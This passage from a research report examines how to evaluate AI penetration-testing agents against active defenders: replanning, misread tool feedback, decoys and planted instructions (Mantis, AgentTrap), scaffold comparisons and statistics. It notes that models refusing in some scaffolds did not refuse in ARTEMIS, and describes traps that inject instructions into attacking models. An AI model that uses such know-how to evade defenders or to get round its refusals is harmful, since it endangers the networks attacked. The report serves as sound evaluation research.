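Better replanning is only one possible reason for the difference. After each detection, a judge told the ZERO-APT attacker what had given it away, which a real defender would not do. Claude Code learned only whether it had succeeded or failed.

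In one ablation, the researchers merged the planning and acting roles into one loop and removed the judge's feedback. Success fell from 79% to 42%, and the share of backtracks that led to a successful step fell from 66% to 19%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed. When they kept the roles and feedback but removed the library of actions with stated preconditions, success fell to 48%.

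The scenario designed to test rerouting, in which a main route is blocked in advance, is the most relevant here. ZERO-APT succeeded in 18 of 20 runs against the weakest defender, 13 against the middle one and 6 against the strongest. Claude Code succeeded in 16, 8 and 5. ZERO-APT has the more elaborate replanning system, but it had almost no advantage against the strongest defender.

### How replanning can hurt

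Searching for a new route creates activity that a defender can notice. Almost all the correct detections by *ZERO-APT*'s weakest defender came from the blocked-route scenario, where the attacker needed four to six rounds instead of two or three. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built a defender agent that looks for failed logins and network scans, among other signs. An attacker that retries a password or scans the network again could therefore provoke another response.

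Frequent replanning can also lead an agent to abandon a good route. In one of Bouchari and colleagues' transcripts, the single agent confirmed a weakness at step 9, spent the next six steps on unrelated guesses, and only later exploited the weakness. In another, the agent found a way past a filter by step 31, then searched image files and other page assets until its budget ran out.

Experiments with games suggest that agents do worse when they plan too often or too rarely. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.3 70B plan at different fixed intervals in two games. It did best at intermediate intervals, and in the game where they measured backtracking, it backtracked most when it planned before every action. They divide the drawbacks of planning into computation, delay and unstable behaviour. Delay did no harm in their games, which paused while the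 agent planned, but a defender can keep working while an attack agent plans.

*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result for a small model in another game. The agent did best when it updated its plan at every step. Success fell by about 15% when it updated the plan only every five steps, which the researchers attribute to outdated plans. They had trained the model to replan at every step, so the comparison favoured that setting.

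The best interval between replans probably depends on how quickly the situation changes. Ideally, an attack agent keeps its plan while the evidence supports it and reconsiders after a surprise. Paglieri and colleagues could not reliably get this behaviour by prompting Llama 3.3, which tended to either always plan or never plan, but a smaller model learned it through training. Current models may follow such an instruction much better, but an assessor should check the logs to see whether they do.

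The tuning of PentestGPT v2 shows the same trade-off in an attack agent. The researchers compared rules for dropping a route, using GPT-4o in 30 runs on undefended practice machines.

| Rule | Subtasks completed | Routes wrongly dropped | Attempts wasted on hopeless routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest to drop a route | 71.2% | 8.4% | 2.1 |
| Chosen rule | 73.8% | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| Slowest to drop a route | 72.1% | 1.2% | 6.9 |

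In a related test, the researchers changed how strongly the agent avoided difficult routes. It completed 68.4% of subtasks when it backtracked 12% of the time, 73.8% at 34%, and 69.8% at 51%. All these differences are small for 30 runs, and the researchers used the same data to choose the best settings.

The best rule for when to drop a route could change once a defender responds. Wasted attempts might then reveal the agent, which favours dropping routes sooner. But wrongly dropping a route would be a more serious mistake if the defender had already closed most of the others. Tuning on passive machines cannot show which effect is larger, so the chosen rule may work poorly in a defended test.

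## Tool feedback and how the agent learns that a defender has acted

An agent can plan around a closed route only after the model detects that it is closed. The model's only evidence is tool feedback, so it can miss a defender's action or mistake it for something else.

### From the defender's action to the model's belief

Suppose the defender in the running example blocks the agent's address instead of replacing the password. The network now drops everything the agent sends. The login tool gets no reply and reports a timeout. Even if the scaffold passes on the whole message, the model has to infer the cause. Its conclusion then enters the history and perhaps the state record.

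A crashed server would produce the same timeout, and so would a fault in the connection between the agent's machine and the test network. If all three causes always produce a timeout, and nothing else does, the model can judge only by how common each cause is:

P(block | timeout) = b / (b + c + f)

When a machine stops answering, the cause may be a block, a crash or a connection fault. If the chances of these events are 6%, 3% and 1% (invented values), the cause is 60% likely to be a block. If another machine on the network answers, the agent can rule out a connection fault, and the chance of a block rises to 67%. But a defender who blocks the agent at the edge of the network cuts it off from every machine at once, which looks just like a lost connection.

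On a passive network, where no defender responds, defenders cause none of the timeouts. It is therefore sensible for an agent to treat every timeout as a fault and try again, so tuning on passive networks will not remove this habit.

The attacker may see effects that the defender did not intend. In one of the 30-host tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the defender had accidentally made its web server unreachable and locked itself out by blocking all traffic before adding the exceptions it needed.

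An agent can also misinterpret a clear refusal. Ghifiardi ran a scripted test in which the defence cut off an attacking client whose access token was still valid. An agent that recorded the token as invalid would have stored a false fact. The test server used different error codes for a missing credential, a cut-off client and a page that did not exist. A scaffold that shortens all three to "request failed" removes the distinction before the model can use it.

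Delays are even harder to interpret. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that holds back its deceptive answers for two to four seconds. A three-second delay on every answer would add 50 minutes to the run of a tool that makes 1,000 requests in sequence. If the scaffold stops tools after ten minutes, the model learns only that the tool did not finish.

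### Five additions to attack agents

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested whether better monitoring and four other additions would improve attack agents. They used 14 practice machines with 204 subtasks in seven categories, and no defender responded. Three of the six systems were chat agents running GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, divided the work between components that all ran GPT-4. People sometimes had to intervene, so the attacks were not fully autonomous.

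The researchers made the additions to the three systems that have several components. The table's first row shows the share of subtasks each system completed without the additions, and the other rows show the reported gains in percentage points.

| Addition | What it does | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | Keeps earlier results across stages of the attack | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
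| Messages between components | Passes one component's results to another in a structured form | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Context-based tool choice | Skips unnecessary or repeated actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Revises the plan after a partial failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | Checks for changes on the network as they happen | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

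Adaptive planning gave the largest gain in two systems, and messages between components gave the largest in PentestGPT. But the sizes of these gains are not reliable. In all three systems, the starting rate and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. The paper presents each gain as the effect of one addition to the basic system. Gains measured that way should overlap, since shared memory and messages both prevent repeated work, and they would be very unlikely to total 100% three times.

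The starting rates also conflict with other results in the paper. For the chat agents, the overall rate is the plain average of the seven category rates. The same calculation gives 46.3% for AutoAttacker, 68.6% for PentestGPT and 73.3% for PenHeal, about 20 to 27 points above the rates in the table. The paper does not explain the difference.

All six systems scored 0% on tasks with short-lived network states, where the agent had to intercept a password as it crossed the network. This is the most relevant result for defended tests. A scaffold that shows output only after a command ends can easily miss such a moment. The monitoring component instead checked the network repeatedly and reacted to events.

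Huang and colleagues write that monitoring resolved this failure, but they do not report the success rate on these tasks afterwards. If the seven categories count equally, raising one from 0% to 100% would add 14 percentage points to the overall success rate. A 5-point gain would therefore mean a success rate of about 35% on these tasks, if nothing else changed.

Timing only partly explains the zero result. Some attempts failed because fixed network settings ruled out the agent's approach. In others, the agent overlooked a login prompt, even when the captured text contained a readable password. Monitoring alone would not fix either problem. The category covered only one technique. The paper's table of user interactions lists none for it, although the text describes specific attempts.

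If a scaffold only reports the results of commands, the agent learns of a defender's action only when it runs a command that the action affects. In the running example, the agent does not learn that the password has changed until it next tries to log in, at turn 300. Regular checks could reveal the change much earlier and leave more time to replan, but they would also create traffic that the defender might notice. A test without a defender cannot measure that risk.

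### When a broken test looks like a brittle agent

Assessors can misread a failure for the same reasons the agent can. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the undefended Dante lab, the eight runs cut short by dropped connections or stalled tools each captured at most one flag. If a defender had been present, an assessor who saw only the scores could have credited it with stopping all eight.

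Faults distort retention when they are more common in one condition than in the other. Let d and u be the defended and undefended success rates in runs that do not break down, and let f_D and f_U be the shares of runs that do. If every breakdown counts as a failure, the measured retention is

R = (d / u) × (1 − f_D) / (1 − f_U)

Breakdowns cancel out of the retention ratio if they end the same share of defended and undefended runs, but defended runs often last longer and so have more time to break down. Suppose faults occur at a constant rate and end 20% of four-hour undefended runs. They would then end 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of twelve-hour defended runs. Measured retention would be 0.51 / 0.80, or 64%, even if the defender had no effect on the other runs. The defended and undefended sessions on the company network differed in length by about this much.

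Faults in the undefended condition raise retention instead. The workstation crashes on the company network would have had this effect if that session had been the baseline.

The software that runs the test can cause failures too. In the exercise where Ghifiardi's defence cut off three agents, another agent lost 19 of its 40 calls to a guard in the test software that restricted which addresses it could request. All 90 of the agents' attempts to export the protected records went to an address that did not exist, so they would have failed even without a defence.

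### Logs, exclusion rules and an inactive defender

The defender's logs are the most direct remedy. If they record the time and target of every action, assessors can tell which of the agent's failures were caused by a block or a changed password, and which were not caused by any defender action and so are not evidence of brittleness.

In Ghifiardi's main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters attacked a test service in 60 sessions, 20 in each of three conditions. The agent exported the records every time the service leaked a real key, but never when the leak was closed or when a planted key replaced the real one. The last two conditions both scored zero, but the logs record that the defence cut off the agent in 19 of the 20 sessions with a planted key and in none of the sessions with the leak closed. The agent could not reach the real key in either condition, so these scores don't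 show whether it could recover.

A second client can show whether the service is still working. In the scripted test, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the defence cut off the attacker, which rules out a crash.

A zero can also come from a broken scoring system. Roh and colleagues checked theirs without an attacker, on fresh copies of 20 targets. They submitted the correct secret to confirm that the system recorded a success, and they also submitted wrong answers. All 166 checks gave the expected result.

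Assessors need to decide in advance which runs to exclude. Ghifiardi set a limit of 10% invalid runs per condition and kept every failure and timeout. Roh and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent appeared to cheat, such as by using a web-search tool. This removed 7 of the 38 recorded runs in one condition. None of the excluded runs had compromised the real target, so the exclusions did not produce the reported result of zero compromises. They changed their cheating-detection software twice during one experiment, then rescored all the runs under its final rules, which changed one verdict.

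Excluding runs with broken connections is riskier, because a successful block can look like a broken connection. A rule that removed every run where the network went silent would remove some of the defender's best results. Testers can avoid this by sending regular messages from the agent's machine to a test machine that the defender cannot touch. If those messages also stop, the test connection has failed. The person who applies the rule should not know which runs had a defender.

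Even with good logs, the presence of a defender can change a test in ways that have nothing to do with its responses. Monitoring software takes up computing power, and a head start gives services more time to fail. A control condition can measure these effects by using a defender that has the same access, software and head start but only observes. If O is the success rate against this inactive defender, retention splits into two parts:

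D / U = (O / U) × (D / O)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs with no defender, 12 with an inactive one and 6 with an active one. Its success rate with an active defender is 37.5% of its rate with none. The set-up alone reduced success to 75% of its original level, and the defender's actions then halved the remainder. An assessor who had only the first and last figures would attribute the whole loss to the defender's actions.

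Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not include this control, but one of their runs came close to it by accident. In the exercise with two linked organisations, the attacker took no hosts even though the alias2-mini defender never detected it. A planned control would have shown whether that result was typical. Another control could let the defender harden the network during its head start and then only watch. Comparing that defender with a fully active one would separate the effects of prevention and response.

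### Planted text and decoys

A defender can also send the agent false information, and in late 2024 several groups began planting text meant to misdirect attacking models. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, which ran decoy services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent broke into a decoy, the reply contained hidden instructions that either trapped it in pointless work or led it to expose its own machine. Pasquini and colleagues waited for the break-in partly because they found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress towards their goal. Mantis was more than 95% effective against agents running GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models.

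That figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models and build scaffolds to resist planted instructions. Newer defences rely more on fake environments, with decoys such as false files, passwords and services, which an agent cannot avoid just by ignoring instructions.

In a defense tested by Roh and colleagues, a language model read the application's source code and planned decoys before the attack. When a client touched a decoy or attacked a likely weak point, a router sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated working copy of the application. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Each attacker made one scored run per task and condition.

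| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys | Only the copy compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

On the new tasks, ARTEX had 0% retention against the real target, but it would have had 80% if successes on the copy counted. The agent could still carry out most of the attacks, but it received no error to suggest that it was attacking the wrong system. The defence succeeded, but this is little evidence of how the agent would cope with a closed route. The defence also had to act early, and in the 40-task test it typically identified ARTEX after 6 requests and 27 seconds.

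The researchers did not compare the decoys with a defence that only blocked the same clients or one that only detected them, so they cannot say how much the deception added. A second version, in which a language model created more decoys during the attack, did not do significantly better.

Across both versions, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. When it became suspicious, it was usually because of an inconsistency, such as a page that returned the same secret whatever the agent asked. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers differed in model, scaffold and instructions, so this gap cannot be attributed to the model alone.

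Instructions can greatly affect how well an agent recognizes decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, a prompt with specific clues raised an agent's rate of correctly identifying open-source honeypots from 19% to 97%. *Rouxii* (2026) tests whether adding knowledge about deception to an attack agent's context improves its decisions. However, a more suspicious agent could avoid real machines that merely look odd, so better decoy detection may not always lead to more successful attacks.

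Decoys can also catch legitimate software. In one of Ghifiardi's exercises, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the planted one, and the defence cut it off. Little is known about how attack agents behave around decoys outside the laboratory. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend public funding for research on honeypots designed for agents, and ask organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agent activity.

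### The same model in different scaffolds

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested the same model in several scaffolds, each with and without the same decoy defence, a comparison that most tests of defended systems lack. The decoy was placed beside a real weakness in a web application, and that weakness stayed open throughout. The decoy's replies changed in response to the agent's behaviour, and if the agent kept pursuing it, the decoy asked for a secret key from the agent's own machine.

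Across eight scaffolds, each tested with two models, successful runs against the real target fell from 46 of 48 to 38, so 83% of the successes remained. The table shows the number of successes out of three runs for the five scaffolds that ran DeepSeek models.

| Scaffold | V4-Flash, no defence | V4-Flash, AgentTrap | V4-Pro, no defence | V4-Pro, AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pentest-ai | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
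| PentAGI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strix | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CAI | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Retention with V4-Flash was 100% in three scaffolds and 0% in the other two, while the scaffolds performed about equally well with the stronger V4-Pro. This is direct evidence that a scaffold can change how well a model withstands an active defence, and that the effect may depend on the model.

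The evidence is weak, however, because a split of three successes against none between any two scaffolds gives a two-sided p-value of 0.1. The study also does not identify which part of the scaffold kept the agent on the real target, but it does explain why some agents protected their keys. Strix ran its tools in a separate environment with no access to the key, while agents running Claude models recognised the request as a trap and refused. CAI told its model to check replies for malicious content, but the model still gave up the key when the request looked like a normal part of the attack.

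AgentTrap tests resistance to distraction rather than recovery after losing access. An agent that ignored the decoy had lost no access, so it didn't need to find another route.

### How memory makes a false observation last

A false observation does more harm if the scaffold stores it. Suppose an agent has an independent 2% chance of using a planted password on each turn that the password is in its context. If the password leaves the context after ten turns, the chance that the agent uses it at least once is 18%. If a state record keeps it there for 100 turns, the chance is 87%.

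PentestGPT's evidence rule and Min and Chen's source check would both accept the planted password, because it did appear in a tool's output. To catch the decoy, a scaffold would need to check the password independently, or lower its trust in everything from the same source when one item proves false. In one run, ARTEX learned from a failed login that an administrator password was a decoy, but still reported a planted key from the same file as genuine.

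False entries can pass from one test to the next. Roh and colleagues ran all their ARTEX tests on a single installation whose database persisted between tasks. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, ARTEX's tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those runs some records came from an earlier attack on the same weakness. Such records could help the agent or mislead it with old decoys. The main result held when the researchers excluded the tasks affected by same-weakness records, but they note that a fresh installation for each run would remove the risk.

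Faults in the test can have the same effect. If the connection drops for five minutes, an agent may record every server as unreachable and avoid them all after the connection returns. The run still ends normally, so testers who exclude only interrupted runs would keep it and count the failure as brittleness. Testers should log short outages and check what the agent wrote in its record during them.

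## Telling a model limit from weak elicitation

An agent may fail after the defender acts even though a route to the goal is still open. If the logs rule out a broken connection, a crashed service and a scoring fault, two explanations remain. The model may be unable to recover with any scaffold, or the testers may not have elicited its full ability, perhaps because the scaffold hid a refused login from the model or lost the record of a second account.

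### What each explanation predicts

A better scaffold should help the same model recover if elicitation is weak, but should change little if the model is the limit. In the second case, a newer model should recover in the original scaffold.

There are also two mixed cases. Either upgrade might be enough by itself, or the two might help only together because the model is too weak to use a good scaffold, for example if it never consults the state record. The table shows invented success rates against a responding defender for each case.

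| Case | Old model, basic scaffold | Old model, better scaffold | New model, basic scaffold | New model, better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the limit | 15% | 20% | 60% | 65% |
| Elicitation is weak | 15% | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Either upgrade is enough | 15% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Both upgrades are necessary | 15% | 15% | 20% | 65% |

Trying only one upgrade can mislead testers. If they give the old model a better scaffold and see almost no change, they could be in the first case or the last. In the last case, a new model could look safe in the basic scaffold and then improve sharply with a better one.

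Anthropic compared three of these four combinations on a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach with no active defences. With ordinary command-line tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without finding the targets. With the Incalmo attack toolkit, the same model took data from all 48 databases. The newer Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with ordinary tools in 2 of 5 trials.

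On the Equifax network, either a better model or the Incalmo toolkit helped. But on 5 of the 9 networks in the wider test, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit, so the scaffold was still a limit there. The Equifax comparison did not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it does not show whether the toolkit still helps once the model improves.

In an earlier experiment by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, one model may have been too weak to use a good scaffold. Six models used the Incalmo scaffold on ten undefended networks. Five at least partly completed a simulation of the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the sixth did not.

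Incalmo also shows why "better scaffold" can be ambiguous. It found and broke into hosts automatically, using attack knowledge its programmers had built in, and they had designed some of its tools with the test networks in mind. Such a toolkit partly replaces skills the model lacks. That doesn't reduce the risk, since an attacker could use the toolkit too, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model itself can recover. To test that, testers should vary the parts of the scaffold that carry information, such as the history, state record and tool feedback, and keep the built-in attack knowledge the same.

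### Varying the model, scaffold and defender together

The clearest test runs every combination of model, scaffold and defender on the same network. Each combination needs the same token budget, because extra compute can raise success by itself. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, shows how to separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. It divides each score into

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

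Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of the model, β_h is the effect of the scaffold, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. The interaction, γ_mh, is how much better or worse a model and scaffold do together than their separate effects predict.

A scaffold's effect on an attack agent's success can be measured both with and without a defender. If the two effects differ, the scaffold may be changing the agent's resilience as well as its general performance.

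| Scaffold | Undefended success | Defended success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Better | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Gain | 20 points | 45 points | 50 points |

The defender lowers the agent's success rate by 45 points with the basic scaffold and by 20 points with the better one, so the interaction between scaffold and defender is 25 points. Testers who used only the basic scaffold would have called the agent brittle and might have blamed the model, although the same model keeps three-quarters of its success with the better scaffold. Repeating all four conditions with a newer model would show whether it needs the better scaffold as much.

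Interactions are expensive to measure because they combine the chance error in four success rates. With n runs in each condition, the standard error is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n)

With 20 runs per condition, the standard error of the interaction is about 20 points, too large to distinguish a 25-point interaction from zero. Detecting an interaction of that size 80% of the time would take about 100 runs per condition, or 400 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 400 runs would cost about $67,000 for one model, not including the cost of the defender.

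The 45-point gain in defended success is much easier to detect because its standard error is only about 14 points with 20 runs per condition. Testers with a small budget should therefore start by comparing the scaffolds' success rates against the defender. This will show whether the first scaffold understated the threat, but not whether the gain comes from better recovery or better attacking in general.

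A free-acting defender complicates the comparison because it responds more often to a noisy scaffold than to a quiet one. The interaction then reflects both how often the defender detects the agent and how well the agent recovers. A scripted defender that always replaces a password ten minutes after the agent first uses it would isolate recovery.

### Floors and ceilings

Differences in percentage points can mislead when success is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a basic scaffold succeeds in 95% of undefended runs and 50% of defended ones, and a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by four in both conditions. Undefended success rises to 98.7% and defended success to 80%. The defended gain is 26 points larger, about the same interaction as in the worked example, because undefended success had little room to rise.

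In the worked example, the better scaffold multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 2.7 without the defense and by 8.5 with it. Because the scaffold's effect still differs on the odds scale, a ceiling effect does not explain the interaction.

A defender who closes the whole network creates a floor effect, because every agent scores 0%. If a better scaffold raises undefended success from 60% to 80% but both scaffolds score 0% against the defender, the interaction is −20 points. The better scaffold then appears to make the agent less resilient, even though neither agent had a route left. The complete shutdowns on MHBench would produce this result for any two scaffolds with different undefended success rates.

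Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed successes and failures on a log-odds scale, partly because simpler methods mislead when success rates are near 0% or 100%. But log-odds have no finite value when every run in a condition succeeds or every run fails. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so no scaffold could improve on that result. To detect any improvement, testers would need a harder network, a shorter time limit or a finer measure, such as the number of hosts taken.

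### How well one scaffold represents a model

Hardy and colleagues also examined how much model rankings depend on the scaffold. They estimated the reliability of rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, across nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (each a model with a scaffold), but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models alone.

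More tasks would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because every task would repeat the advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds, reliability can reach only

V_M / (V_M + V_MS / n)

Some differences between models persist across scaffolds (variance V_M), while others arise because some models work better with particular scaffolds (variance V_MS). If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.50 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three. Testing on more networks does not raise these limits, so an assessor who adds ten networks but keeps the same scaffold may learn little about the model itself.

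These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. But large differences between scaffolds are common outside security. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Small tests can exaggerate such differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds, with 15 customer-service tasks per combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8 tasks in its worst scaffold and 11 in its best. When the researchers reran Sonnet in its best scaffold with identical settings, it solved 13. Chance alone changed the score by two tasks, while the gap between scaffolds was three.

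### ARTEMIS on a live university network

The most realistic scaffold comparison for attack agents took place on a working university network of about 8,000 hosts. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) gave the same targets to ten security professionals, several existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built for long attacks. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model keeps a task list and notes, starts other agents with task-specific instructions, and sends their findings to a separate checker. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises its progress, clears the context and starts a new session.

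The total score combined the technical difficulty and severity of each valid weakness.

| Scaffold | Model | Weaknesses reported | Valid | Total score | Professionals outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 |
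| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

ARTEMIS's headline result, second place overall, came from a version that used several models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. No other scaffold ran this mixture, so we can't tell from that result how much the scaffold contributed. The fair comparison is between the three systems that ran only GPT-5, where ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent and 1.4 times as much as Codex.

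This is limited evidence that weak scaffolds had hidden some of GPT-5's ability. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 found only two more valid weaknesses than either of the other GPT-5 systems. Its two critical findings were worth 14 points each under the scoring rules, or 28 points of its 34-point lead over CyAgent. Each system had only one scored run, so luck could account for much of the gap. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for meaningful hypothesis tests.

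The agents also ran for different lengths of time. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the researchers scored the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. Part of a scaffold's function is to keep the model working, but repeatedly restarting Codex over ten hours might have closed some of the gap. On Cybench, a set of short security challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

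Three other scaffolds found nothing. The models refused in Claude Code and in MAPTA, an attack system with three specialised roles, but the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS, so those two results are little evidence of what the models can do. Incalmo, which had done so well on simulated networks, stalled early because of its rigid task structure. A scaffold that works well on one kind of target can therefore lead testers to underestimate a model's ability on another.

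The university had real security controls, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so this report does not count the test as defended. The results show how scaffolds affect the search for weaknesses, but not how they affect recovery after a defender acts.

### Have general coding agents caught up?

General coding agents now score close to specialist attack scaffolds on web challenges. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested three coding agents on XBOW, a benchmark of 104 undefended web challenges, and ran each combination of agent and model twice. They compared the averages with published results for two specialist scaffolds that used the same or a closely matching model.

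| Scaffold | Type | Model | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | General | GPT-5 | 50% |
| OpenCode | General | GPT-5 | 53% |
| Codex | General | GPT-5 | 67% |
| MAPTA | Specialist | GPT-5 | 77% |
| Codex | General | GPT-5.2 | 80% |
| PentestGPT v2 | Specialist | GPT-5.2 | 85% |
| Codex | General | GPT-5.5 | 92% |

Codex scored about 10 points below MAPTA and about 5 points below PentestGPT v2's best trial, or about 3 points below PentestGPT v2's average of 83%. These gaps are smaller than Codex's leads of 14 and 17 points over the other two coding agents with the same model. Part of those leads may exist because OpenAI designed Codex for its own models.

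A scaffold's measured gain depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. PentestGPT v2 gains 31 points over its developers' own reactive loop, but most of that gain disappears when the baseline is Codex. A specialist scaffold can seem to bring out a lot of extra ability when it mainly makes up for a poor baseline.

More effort can also make elicitation worse. Dhakal and colleagues tried two security-specific prompts in Codex with GPT-5, which lowered its average from 70 challenges to 61 and 64. Sperisen and colleagues got Claude Code through RAND's challenges without security expertise in their prompts, and people mainly stepped in when a process hung.

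GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5 in an unchanged scaffold, as we would expect if the model were the limit. The researchers raised the spending limit per challenge with each new model, but this explains only part of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also concluded that the model was the dominant factor on the undefended Dante lab.

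The comparison with specialist scaffolds has several weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun those scaffolds, about 40 of the challenges needed repairs, and budgets differed. The results also cover only single web applications, where an agent has little to remember. Scaffolds made a larger difference on the networks where Anthropic tested Incalmo, although the models in that test are now old.

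Some evidence suggests that specialist scaffolds have an advantage against stronger defenders. *ZERO-APT*'s own scaffold only matched Claude Code against the weakest defender but beat it against the strongest, although the judge's detailed feedback may have helped. The narrow gap on XBOW is weak evidence that general coding agents are as resilient as specialist ones until someone tests both without that feedback and against defenders that change the network.

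### Giving the agent the correct state

Comparing whole scaffolds shows whether the scaffold matters, but not which part failed. A more precise test would wait until the defender acts, then give the agent a correct summary of its situation. The summary should contain only what the agent had already discovered, updated for the defender's changes. In the running example, it would list the old password as invalid and the second account as untried. No published study appears to have run this test on an attack agent.

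Testers could save the network, message history and state record when the defender replaces the password, then continue many runs from that point with different amounts of help. The results below are invented.

| Help after the password change | Runs that recover (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A reminder to review the plan | 30 |
| The reminder and the correct state | 65 |
| The reminder, the correct state and the next account to try | 85 |

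The reminder is a control, because any new message might prompt the agent to stop and think. It helps 10 runs. The correct state helps another 35, which suggests that false, missing or overlooked information was the main problem. Naming the next account helps another 20, which suggests that planning was the problem in those runs. The last 15 fail even when the agent has been told which account to use next, perhaps because its tools are inadequate or it can't carry out the step.

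If an agent does better when given the correct state, the scaffold is not always at fault. The original context may already have contained the same facts, in which case the model failed to use them. A failure to choose the next account does not prove a permanent model limit, since a better planning scaffold might fix it. The case for a model limit is much stronger if a newer model recovers in the same scaffold with the same information.

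### Hints in steps

Giving an agent graded hints can show whether it failed to find a weakness or failed to exploit it. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of help, ranging from detailed hints to just the host. It found all four at least once. They concluded that it mainly had trouble recognising weaknesses, not carrying out the attack.

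The results for individual weaknesses are less orderly. According to the paper's table, the agent found one weakness with the medium hints and with only the host, but not with the most detailed hints. It found another with the most detailed hints and the low-level ones, but not with those in between. The agent had only one attempt at each level, so these reversals are probably chance, and testers would need repeated runs to tell which level of help makes the difference. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* found a similar overall pattern, in which specific clues helped every system but a network map alone did little.

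No published study appears to have used stepped hints after a defender's response. Such hints would have to avoid revealing new weaknesses. Otherwise the agent could succeed by starting a fresh attack, and testers would not learn whether it could have recovered with what it already knew.

### What transcripts can show

Transcripts can show that an agent had the evidence it needed and failed to use it, as in the stalled PentestGPT runs on Bob and Tr0ll. But transcripts can also make a scaffold problem look like a model problem. Sonnet 3.5 concluded that the Equifax environment was too restricted, which looks like poor judgement, but the same model completed the attack once its tools handled the technical details. ARTEMIS reported some failed logins as successful because it misread a redirect to the login page. A person using a browser would have noticed the failure at once, so either better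 feedback or a better model might have prevented the mistake.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on private scenarios based on real incidents, with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. It sorts failures in long attacks into useful categories, including context drift, wrong choices between routes, dead-end plans, poor troubleshooting and actions that do not match the real state of the system.

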